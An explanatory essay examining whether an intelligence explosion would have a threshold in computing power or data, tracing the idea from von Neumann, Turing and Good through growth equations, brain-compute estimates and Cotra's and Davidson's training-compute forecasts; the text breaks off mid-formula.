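# The information singularity: whether an intelligence explosion has a threshold in data or computing power

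## What a threshold for an intelligence explosion would mean

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence far beyond the human level, driven by AI systems that help to build better AI systems. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, whether or not human researchers still take part. Parts of it already exist. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, mentions AI systems that have found more efficient ways to multiply matrices, helped to write the code of newer systems and run experiments to improve them. Such progress could continue for a long time without causing an intelligence explosion. The question is whether passing some amount of computing power or data would cause one, and whether anyone can state that amount as a number.

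The phrase "information singularity" has no agreed definition, and the meaning of "singularity" has shifted. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted this recollection and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered the creation of superhuman intellect central to the singularity. In mathematics, the relevant kind of singularity is a moment when a quantity in a model goes to infinity. The word "information" is most naturally read as a claim about the cause, namely that enough data, or enough processing of it, would trigger the singularity.

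### Critical size in automata, minds and machines

The threshold idea is older than the field of artificial intelligence. Von Neumann described it in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, published after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). He noted that living things have evolved far more elaborate descendants, whereas machine tools are more complicated than the parts they make. A machine that builds another must also contain a full description of it and rules for assembling it, which suggests that each generation should be simpler than the last. To reconcile these observations, von Neumann proposed that construction is degenerative below a "critical size" but can become "explosive" above it, if properly arranged, so that each automaton can produce others more complex and capable than itself.

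He supported part of this with a design for a workshop floating among a large supply of elementary parts. Unit A reads a coded description of any machine and builds that machine, using up the description in the process. Unit B copies descriptions. Unit C runs the other two in order, so that B copies the description, A builds from one copy, and C attaches the remaining copy to the finished machine and releases it. Given the description of A, B and C together, the workshop builds a second workshop as complex as itself, with its own description attached. If the description also includes another device, D, the workshop builds D as well. A random change in the description of D then passes to later generations, while a change in the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

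So complexity need not fall from one generation to the next, and heritable change is possible. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* point out that von Neumann wanted the least complexity at which evolution by natural selection could work, which requires more than the copying that crystals can do. But the design does not show that automata can improve by themselves. In a later manuscript, von Neumann listed as a separate question whether construction can progress from less to more efficient automata, and wrote that answering it would first require a clearer definition of "efficiency".

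Von Neumann guessed that the critical size was "in the millions" of parts, assuming one or two dozen kinds of simple part, but said he had no good estimate. He also said that nobody yet knew how to measure complication, and that the number would depend on what counts as a part. A later paper, *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, makes the idea more exact. It assigns each entity a "generation rank" and proves that the rank falls from parent to descendant in most cases, and that a threshold of rank exists. These proofs are about the capacity to reproduce, not intelligence.

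Alan Turing applied a similar idea to thought in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), while answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. He compared an idea put into a machine with a neutron entering an atomic pile, an early form of nuclear reactor. The disturbance dies away if the pile is below the critical size, but grows until it destroys the pile if the pile is large enough. Turing suggested that most human minds are sub-critical, meaning that an idea presented to one produces on average less than one idea in reply. A smallish proportion are super-critical, and in these a single idea may grow into a whole theory. He then asked whether a machine could be super-critical.

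The arithmetic behind the comparison is a geometric series. If each idea provokes an average of m new ideas, one idea from outside leads to a total of 1 + m + m² + m³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − m) as long as m is below 1. The total is 2 ideas when m is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. Once m reaches 1, there is no finite total. Turing did not estimate m for any machine or say what would raise it; the storage figures elsewhere in his paper concern imitating a person in conversation. The following year he predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). He did not explain how this would happen, but the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism.

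Good gave a first version of this idea in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959). He argued that once people design a good enough machine, at a cost of say $100 million, it can design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. He also thought that no mechanical brain would be of much use until it was "somewhere near to the critical size". If so, the world would go quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. This is a clear early statement that an explosion has a threshold in size, but Good introduced it with "it seems probable" and gave no calculation.

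The better-known version is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The argument is short:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

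Step 3 nearly follows from the definition, although the definition compares the machine with individuals, and designing computers takes large teams. Step 4 also requires that the gains from one machine to the next not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the successor designs one 5 per cent better, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Good gave no reason to rule this out. He expected electronic components to run perhaps a million times faster than neurons, which might favour large early gains, but he did not build this into the argument.

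Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, in a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. To the objection that building a machine with merely human intelligence is pointless because people are cheaper to make, he replied that at double the cost the machine could probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no derivation for the factor of two. He called the paper speculative but didn't apologize for it, because he thought early work needs the most speculation.

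### What is supposed to explode

The word "explosion" leaves it open what is rising and how far. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed definitions that help to sort this out. For Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a singularity is an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. From this he gets three different events:

- An intelligence explosion is rapidly increasing intelligence far beyond the human level.
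- An intelligence singularity is infinite intelligence in finite time.
- A speed explosion is a rapid increase in computational resources; if the increase is infinite, it is a speed singularity.

An intelligence explosion can therefore happen without anything becoming infinite. Hardly anyone defends the infinite version as a forecast. Hutter expects the laws of physics to rule out a singularity in the strict sense, and Ord is not sure that anyone working on the subject believes in one. Proponents of a model with a singularity usually claim that its curve fits well for a while, possibly across a very large range of capability, before growth stops following it.

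A speed explosion does not by itself make anyone more intelligent. If a society of simulated people is moved to a computer twice as fast, an outsider sees everything in it happen in half the time. If the simulated world speeds up along with its inhabitants, they notice nothing, and none of them becomes cleverer. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither insiders nor outsiders experience one. Faster thinking may lead to greater intelligence if the thinkers use the extra time to design better minds or computers, and Ray Solomonoff built an early mathematical model on machines that speed up their own development. But this is a further step, so a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion may have different thresholds.

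### Compute, data and efficiency

Most modern proposals define the threshold in terms of the inputs to AI development. One of these inputs is compute, the arithmetic that computers do. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and the size of a computing job is the total number of FLOP it takes. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs each second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day completes about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. People who compare a brain with a computer are usually comparing speeds.

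AI developers use compute in three main ways. Training compute is the total used to produce a model by adjusting its internal numbers to fit a large body of data. Running the finished model takes more compute for every answer it gives and every hour of research it does. Researchers also use compute for experiments, in which they test ideas by training many unreleased trial models. A laboratory could have enough compute to train a capable model but too little to run a million copies of it, or enough to run the copies but too little to test the ideas they produce.

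Data can be measured in tokens or in bits. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Bits are a stricter measure of information. Good's 1965 paper gives the formula −log₂ q for the number of bits in a proposition to which one assigns probability q, so learning that something with a probability of one in eight is true yields 3 bits. A text can have many tokens but very little information if, for example, it repeats one sentence a hundred thousand times.

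Methods also improve, reducing the compute needed for a given result, which complicates any figure in FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency measures this reduction. If a result that once took 10^24 FLOP now takes 10^23, efficiency has risen tenfold. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some base year. With a tenfold gain, 10^25 physical FLOP are equivalent to 10^26 FLOP in the base year. Ord describes recent economic models that treat AI research labour in much the same way, as compute multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it. He notes that efficiency or labour explodes in these models, which do not include intelligence as such.

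### The growth equation

A common way to model the loop is to let the speed of improvement depend on the capability already reached. Let A stand for capability, or for efficiency, and t for time. Then

dA/dt = k × A^p

The left side is the rate at which A is rising at a given moment. The constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p, which Ord writes as r, determines how strongly present capability affects the rate of improvement. If p is 0, existing capability makes no difference and A rises in a straight line. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement. If p is 2, doubling A makes improvement four times as fast.

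Take k = 1 and let A start at 1. For p = 1 the solution is the exponential A = e^t. For p = 2, dividing both sides by A² and adding up over time gives 1 − 1/A = t, or

A = 1/(1 − t)

This passes every finite value before t = 1. It is the same formula as the one for the total of ideas in Turing's sub-critical mind, with time in place of m. At other values of p the curves look like this:

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 | p = 2 |
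|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 2.57 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 2.84 | 100 |
| 9 | 30 | about 8,100 | 10 billion | beyond the singularity |

The doubling times show why a curve can reach infinity by a finite date. With p = 2, A takes half a unit of time to go from 1 to 2, a quarter to go from 2 to 4, and an eighth to go from 4 to 8. There are infinitely many doublings, but their times add up to 1. With p = 1, every doubling takes equally long, so the total has no limit. With p = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before it. Any p above 1 makes each doubling shorter than the last by a constant factor and so produces a singularity, which comes at t = 10 when p = 1.1. Early on, though, the curves for p = 1 and p = 1.1 are close, with A at 2.69 and 2.84 respectively when t = 0.99. Someone who saw only the start of the process,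 with ordinary measurement errors, could easily mistake a singular curve for an exponential.

Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. Ord points out that the division between singular growth and growth that is exponential or slower comes from assuming that dA/dt is a power of A. If dA/dt is A × log A instead, A grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. If dA/dt is some function f(A), the time A takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from its starting level to infinity. There is a singularity only if that integral is finite and f stays above zero over the whole range.

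### Thresholds on a level and thresholds on a rate

A threshold on a level is an amount, such as a number of parts, operations or tokens. A threshold on a rate concerns how much each improvement speeds up the next, and in the growth equation it lies at p = 1. Finding one threshold would not settle the other, though people often speak as if it would. If p is constant, the equation has no threshold on a level. When p = 2, the singularity comes at t = 1/(k × A₀), where A₀ is the starting level, so a system that starts with a tenth of the capability follows the same curve from an earlier point and takes ten times as long to reach the singularity. When p is below 1, no starting level is high enough to produce a singularity.

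Anyone who claims that an explosion begins at a certain amount of compute is therefore claiming that the growth equation changes there. This could well be true. For example, some step in AI research might be beyond every system under a certain size. Humans would then set the pace at that step, whatever machines did at the other steps, and the feedback loop would close only when a system could take over the step. But the case for such a change has to rest on facts about research, because a growth equation with a fixed exponent does not imply one.

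Ord's example of A × log A has a threshold in the level of A. At A = 1 the logarithm is zero, so A does not change. A system that starts at 1.1 grows slowly at first, to about 7 at t = 3, then reaches 182 at t = 4 and about 1.4 million at t = 5. One that starts at 0.9 shrinks towards zero. This is a critical size much like the one von Neumann described, with decline below it and explosive growth above it. But its value depends entirely on the unit used to measure A, so it doesn't correspond to any particular capability until someone defines what a capability of 1 is.

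Physicists have dealt with the same difficulty in the case Turing borrowed from them. Whether a chain reaction sustains itself depends on the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. That number must reach 1, and the condition is the same for every pile. Mass comes into it because neutrons escape through the surface, and a larger lump has less surface for its volume. But the mass at which the number reaches 1 varies with everything else that affects the neutrons:

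- **Density.** Squeeze the material to twice its density and a neutron travels half as far between collisions, so a critical ball needs only half the radius. It has an eighth of the volume at twice the density, and so a quarter of the mass.
- **Purity.** Atoms that absorb neutrons without splitting raise the mass required, and with enough of them no mass will do.
- **Shape.** A sheet of the same metal, if it is thin enough, never becomes critical however much metal it contains.

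A critical mass in kilograms is thus well defined only for a stated density, purity and shape. Similarly, a compute threshold in FLOP means little unless the methods, the data and the division of compute between training, running models and experiments are also specified. Effective compute adjusts for the methods, somewhat as one might adjust a critical mass for density, but not for the data or the division of compute.

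The nuclear pile models a weaker kind of runaway growth than the word "explosion" suggests. If each fission causes a constant number of further fissions above 1, and the time between fissions stays the same, the number of neutrons grows exponentially (p = 1). Criticality marks the point where a process starts to grow instead of dying away, not the point where exponential growth becomes singular. Von Neumann, Turing and Good all had this weaker kind of threshold in mind, and none gave a reason why successive improvements should come at ever shorter intervals.

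An intelligence explosion in Hutter's sense may not require crossing a threshold. Capability that doubled every month for three years would rise by a factor of about 69 billion, with p at exactly 1 throughout. A p of 2 would not guarantee an explosion, because Ord acknowledges that a practical or conceptual upper limit may exist. If that limit were twice the starting level, growth would stop after one doubling.

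## Computing hardware equal to a human brain

The human brain is the obvious candidate for a threshold level of computing power. People do AI research with their brains, so if a computer can do whatever a brain can, a brain's worth of computing power is enough to replace one researcher, given the right software. With a figure for that power, one can also look up when such a machine becomes affordable. Writers have estimated the brain's storage in bits and its speed in operations per second.

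### What a brain stores

In his 1950 paper, Turing reported estimates of the brain's storage capacity from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. He inclined to the lower values, and thought that most of the capacity held visual impressions and very little served the higher types of thinking. He guessed that a machine would need no more than 10^9 bits to pass for a person in written conversation, "at any rate against a blind man". That is half the size he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

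Turing thought the problem was "mainly one of programming" and did not expect anything to happen merely because machines reached 10^9 bits. He thought they were probably fast enough already, since their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that at that rate sixty people could finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 10^9). He preferred the quicker method of programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it.

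The psychologist Thomas Landauer later reached the same order of magnitude from experiments, estimating in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986) that an adult retains around 10^9 bits from experience. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains the method. Landauer analysed studies in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, and then took tests that could detect even vague memories. He compared their scores with those of people who had never encountered the material, converted the difference into bits, and divided by the time spent memorizing. The result was about two bits a second for every kind of material, which adds up to somewhat more than 10^9 bits over a lifetime.

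Merkle thought this estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten, and noted that Landauer had not measured skills such as riding a bicycle. But other work also suggests that people keep very little of what reaches them. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated that the senses take in about 10^9 bits a second, while human behaviour has an information throughput of about 10 bits a second. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated that knowledge of English, from its sounds to the meanings of its words, takes up 12.5 million bits, about 1 per cent of Landauer's total.

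Merkle concluded that a machine with human abilities might need little more hardware than was available in 1988, if people knew how to organize it. Landauer's speculation makes this doubtful. He suggested that people retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has far more capacity than it needs to store them. If so, 10^9 bits, about a thousandth of the storage in a 128-gigabyte phone, measures what a person has learned, not the size of the machine needed to use it.

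### Scaling up from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated speed instead. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with a piece of nervous tissue whose function programmers could already imitate:

1. The retina sends signals to the brain along about a million fibres, each reporting on edges or motion in one small patch of the image.
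2. It handles about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

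The last step is the most likely source of error. It assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much useful computing as a cubic centimetre of retina, but there is no particular reason to scale by volume. Moravec's paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by neuron count would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000, for a total of 10^12. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he once scaled by neuron count himself and got 10^13.

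Moravec checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, or a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov's brain worked at one thirtieth efficiency when playing chess, but he had no separate measurement of that efficiency. A brain estimate ten times higher would have fitted just as well with an efficiency of one three-hundredth.

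Moravec based his case for the importance of hardware on the history of AI. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the machines available to AI programs stayed at around 1 MIPS because funding shrank and more groups shared it. AI made little progress. Once researchers had 10 MIPS, good programs for reading printed text appeared, and at 100 MIPS programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. This is decent evidence that hardware held AI back, though it doesn't show that a particular amount of computing power would set off runaway growth. Moravec himself pictured progress as a flood slowly covering a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands and social interaction among the peaks, and this picture has no threshold in it.

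He also expected a delay between the first machine with the computing power of a brain and its use for AI. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his estimate for the brain, but he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when people were so much cheaper. He therefore predicted human-like machines in the 2020s, when he expected the hardware to cost about $1,000.

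### From one brain to 2045

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used estimates of this kind to predict a date for the Singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) used Moravec's 10^14 alongside two other estimates. The first came from Lloyd Watts, who built working models of parts of the auditory system and estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10^11 calculations a second. The regions involved contain at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, so multiplying by 1,000 gives 10^14 for the whole brain. The second came from a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which needed 10^8 calculations a second, or 10^4 per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to 10^15. Kurzweil then rounded up to 10^16 to be conservative.

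This figure is the computing power needed to do what the brain does, by any method. Copying a particular person's mind would take much more, because the copy would have to reproduce what happens inside individual neurons. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, multiplies 10^11 neurons by 10^3 connections per neuron, 10^2 transactions a second per connection and 10^3 calculations per transaction, which gives 10^19 calculations a second.

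To get from one brain to all of humanity, Kurzweil multiplied 10^16 by 10^10 people, which gives 10^26 calculations a second. He compared this with the computing capacity that the world would produce in a year:

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| World spending on computation in a year | $10^12 | $10^12 |
| Capacity produced in a year | 10^26 | 10^35 |
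| Multiple of all living human brains | 1 | 1 billion |

Kurzweil estimated that in the early 2030s, the computing capacity of a year's new machines would match that of all living human brains, about 10^26 calculations per second. He said that this would not be the Singularity, because it would not yet bring a profound expansion of intelligence. He set the date of the Singularity at 2045, when he expected a year's new machines to have a billion times the capacity of all living human brains.

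Kurzweil gave no reason for choosing a billion. A multiple of a thousand would put the date in the late 2030s. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a page-by-page reconstruction of the argument, also questions the choice. It says that the number might serve as an upper bound on when something disruptive should have happened, but that it is unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough. Kurzweil also uses other multiples. Elsewhere in the same chapter, he describes the Singularity as an expansion of human intelligence "by a factor of trillions". The publisher's description of a later book by Kurzweil keeps the 2045 date but gives a millionfold enhancement. These figures may not all measure the same thing, but if the date followed from the multiple, changing the multiple should have changed the date.

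The multiplication also leaves out machines that improve machines. In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that a vast machine intelligence would improve its own hardware and software in an accelerating process. But he did not use the strength of that feedback to calculate the date. He chose 2045 because a level on a chart reaches a height that year that he considered impressive.

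The chart depends on what he called the law of accelerating returns. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, says that the rate of exponential growth then itself grows exponentially. Let A be the computing power that a dollar buys, starting at 1, and let its growth rate be g × e^(ct), with g and c constant. The solution satisfies

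dA/dt = A × (g + c × log A)

where log is the natural logarithm. As in the A × log A example in the previous section, A stays finite at every date, so even if the law held forever, the curve would have no singularity in 2045 or any other year.

Kurzweil's forecast also relied heavily on the law. For $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations a second in the early 2030s and 10^26 in the mid-2040s, performance would have to double about every six months, whereas Moravec's estimate for the late 1990s was every twelve months. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* suggests that Kurzweil may have chosen examples that fit the law, since many technologies have not followed it.

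Computing hardware soon fell behind Kurzweil's forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations a second by around 2020. Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip, then cost around $10,000 and performed about 10^14 operations a second, so $1,000 bought about 10^13, or a thousandth of the forecast. Consumer graphics cards were better value, but not by a factor of a thousand. Kurzweil had said that a thousandfold error in his estimate for the brain would delay the Singularity by only about eight years. A thousandfold shortfall in hardware would cause the same delay if growth then continued at the pace he assumed, but the shortfall is a reason to doubt that pace.

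### How firm is the figure for one brain?

The most careful review of these estimates is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and considered four methods:

- **Mechanistic.** Count events in the brain and assign some amount of computation to each. A simple version multiplies 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections and one firing a second, which gives 10^15 FLOP/s if each signal costs one operation.
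- **Functional.** Scale up from a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, as Moravec did.
- **Limit.** Use physics to find a ceiling. The physicist Rolf Landauer (not the psychologist) showed that erasing a bit requires a minimum amount of energy. Dividing the brain's power consumption, about 20 watts, by that minimum allows at most about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations a second.
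- **Communication.** Measure the traffic between neurons and compare it with the traffic inside computers of known speed. The research group AI Impacts got between 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s this way, but Carlsmith did not vet the method.

Carlsmith gave most weight to the mechanistic method, and found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and less than 10 per cent likely that more than 10^21 is needed. He said that he was not a neuroscientist, that neuroscience had no consensus on the matter, and that his choice of experts may have favoured low figures.

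Much of the disagreement is about how much biological detail matters. In a 2008 study of brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a coarse model of groups of neurons would need 10^15 FLOP/s, and one that tracks the random behaviour of single molecules would need 10^43. If detail below the level of the neuron makes no difference to what a person can do, most of the computation in the larger figure is unnecessary. But nobody has shown how much detail is enough, even for very small brains. Researchers have had a map of the connections among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but Carlsmith noted in 2020 that nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of contexts.

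The estimates near 10^15 are also less independent than they look. Most published mechanistic estimates use the same multiplication and differ mainly in the values they assume for the number of connections and the firing rate. As Carlsmith points out, if the basic approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide.

A reliable estimate of the brain's computing power would set only an upper limit on the computing power needed for human-level work. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when the only example is an old one. Counting the old bridge's bricks tells you that that many are enough, but not how few a better design would need. A program that did AI research by methods unlike the brain's might need much less computing power.

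### Past the mark

Whether machines have passed the mark depends on whose figure one uses. Nvidia's B200, a chip that many data centres installed in 2025, has a rated speed of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in AI work. The AI company xAI had about 200,000 Nvidia chips in its Colossus data centre in Memphis that year, most of them from the previous generation, which run at about 10^15 FLOP/s each. The total is around 2 × 10^20. Ignoring the differences between an instruction, a calculation and a FLOP, this gives:

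| Estimate for one brain | Operations per second | Brains per B200 | Brains per data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 20 | 2 million |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | 2 | 200,000 |
| Kurzweil, same functions | 10^16 | 0.2 | 20,000 |
| Kurzweil, copying a person | 10^19 | 0.0002 | 20 |
| Carlsmith, probably no more than this | 10^21 | 0.000002 | 0.2 |

A single chip's rated speed therefore exceeds two of these figures and the data centre's exceeds four, although real programs seldom reach these peak speeds. Kurzweil's figure of 10^26 for all living people is still about 500,000 times the data centre's speed.

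By Moravec's figures, a B200 has the speed of twenty brains but less than a five-hundredth of the memory of one. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, or 10^14 bytes in all, and a B200 has about 180 gigabytes of fast memory. Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers is far lower, at 10^9 bits, so the same chip could hold the memories of more than a thousand people. Carlsmith warned that his estimates assume enough memory, and enough bandwidth to use it, and that FLOP/s are often not what limits an AI system.

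Supercomputers reached Moravec's speed much earlier. Kurzweil's book gives a projected speed of 3.6 × 10^14 calculations a second for IBM's Blue Gene/L, due for completion around the book's publication in 2005. No intelligence explosion followed, so a machine as fast as a brain is not enough to start one.

Defenders of the brain comparison can fairly answer that they never said hardware alone would be enough. Turing saw programming as the difficulty from the start. In an interview published in Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil called the arrival of the software more controversial than that of the hardware, and in his book he described hardware capacity as "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to take about a decade longer, with brain scanning as the main source of ideas, because scanning resolution and databases of brain models were doubling roughly every year. But AI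 Impacts observes that he never converted this progress into years of software development, so his estimate of a decade has little support.

The reply also weakens the original claim. If brain-sized hardware is necessary, there should be some reason why less would not be enough, and Carlsmith's bridge comparison explains why counting the brain's operations cannot provide one. The estimates can still support a weaker claim, that if someone finds software about as efficient as the brain, a machine of this size will be able to run it.

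This conditional still matters, because hardware may be plentiful by the time the software arrives. The Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* raises the possibility of such an "overhang", in which the missing idea arrives when the processing power to run a human mind is already cheap. At 10^15 FLOP/s per mind, a data centre like Colossus could go from no artificial researchers to 200,000 as soon as it had the program, if it had enough memory. At 10^21, it could not run even one at full speed. Carlsmith's uncertainty therefore covers both a sudden large increase in researchers and almost none. Even a large increase would leave open whether each improvement speeds up the next.

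In machine learning, training turns compute and data into programs that nobody would know how to write by hand. This supports Moravec's view that hardware sets the pace of AI, but it also means that he and Kurzweil should have estimated the compute needed to train a system rather than to run it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition system that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. His colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore used Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computing power as one input to an estimate of training compute.

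## Training compute needed for human-level research ability

*AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes Cotra's use of training compute as a later version of the method that Moravec and Kurzweil applied to the brain's speed. Training compute is meant to indicate when somebody could have the program for an artificial worker, whereas the brain's speed helps to estimate how many such workers a data centre could then run.

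### Six guesses from biology

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" AI with the methods of 2020, if researchers had two to five years to find a suitable design. She defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI able to raise the growth of the world economy from about 3 per cent a year to about 30 per cent. Nobody could calculate the compute directly, so she used six biological quantities as "anchors" for her estimate.

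Three of the anchors share a formula:

training compute = F × H × N

F is the number of FLOP the model uses per second of thinking at human speed, N is the number of examples it must learn from, and H is the number of seconds of thinking each example takes. Cotra set F at 10^16, ten times her central figure for the brain, to allow for designs cruder than the brain's. She assumed that N grows in proportion to the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) raised to the power of about 0.8. She expected about 3 × 10^14 parameters, based on the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks.

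H is the "effective horizon length". Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, defines this as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. One word may be enough for a model that predicts the next word, but the answer may take months to arrive for a model that learns to run research projects. Cotra thought H could plausibly be anything from one second to several years, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. She divided the range into short, medium and long horizons and made each an anchor.

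| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Examples of about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | One parameter for each byte of the human genome, examples of about 5 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Examples of about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
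| Long horizon | Examples of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because AI models learn from far more experience than people do. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read. She then gave less weight to the low totals. DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar used about 10^23 FLOP in 2019, at a cost of around $1 million, and if a somewhat larger run were enough to transform the economy, some company would probably have paid for it already. This moved the median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

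To estimate the computation done by evolution, Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm, around 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. That gives 10^25 FLOP per second for roughly 10^16 seconds, or about 10^41 FLOP in total. AlphaStar's training run is equivalent to a hundredth of a second of evolution at a time when the most advanced animals were something like tiny jellyfish. Training seems to be much more efficient than natural selection, and Cotra put the chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough at about 90 per cent. But the figure excludes the compute needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, which could be large.

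Cotra tested the genome anchor with a smaller example. Suppose that a network using 10^11 FLOP for each second of play is large enough to pick up a new video game as a person would. If it needs only as many parameters as a mouse's genome has bytes, and one hour-long example for each, training takes

10^11 × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10^8 = 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP

Runs of about this size were already possible in 2020, but nobody had produced such a network despite various attempts. Cotra considered this substantial evidence against the anchor.

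The horizon length is harder to test. Long horizons might be unavoidable if the crucial ability is to learn new skills over months, as people do. But trainers can reward each sensible step before the final result is known, and a model that has learned short steps of reasoning can combine them. Cotra's illustrative calculation assumes that a fixed share of the training examples teaches skills that take a second, the same share of the remainder teaches skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. Nobody had measured this share. If it is 80 per cent, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If it is 20 per cent, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute.

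The weighted mixture has a median near 10^35 FLOP. Cotra combined it with forecasts of computer prices, spending and improvements in methods to get a median date of about 2050.

### From a fifth of the work to all of it

The economic researcher Tom Davidson started from Cotra's distribution but set a harder target. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Davidson put the compute needed to train AGI at 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods, ten times as much as for Cotra's transformative AI. He put the requirement for AI that can do a fifth of those tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, at 10^32 FLOP.

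The factor of 10^4 between these figures is a guess based on several weak clues. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's. Davidson thought two more improvements of that size might be enough, which suggests a factor of about 10^5. Comparing the sizes and abilities of brains suggests about 10^2. He considered anything from 10 to 10^8 possible.

To turn the distance into a time, he modelled the growth of the largest training run:

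effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

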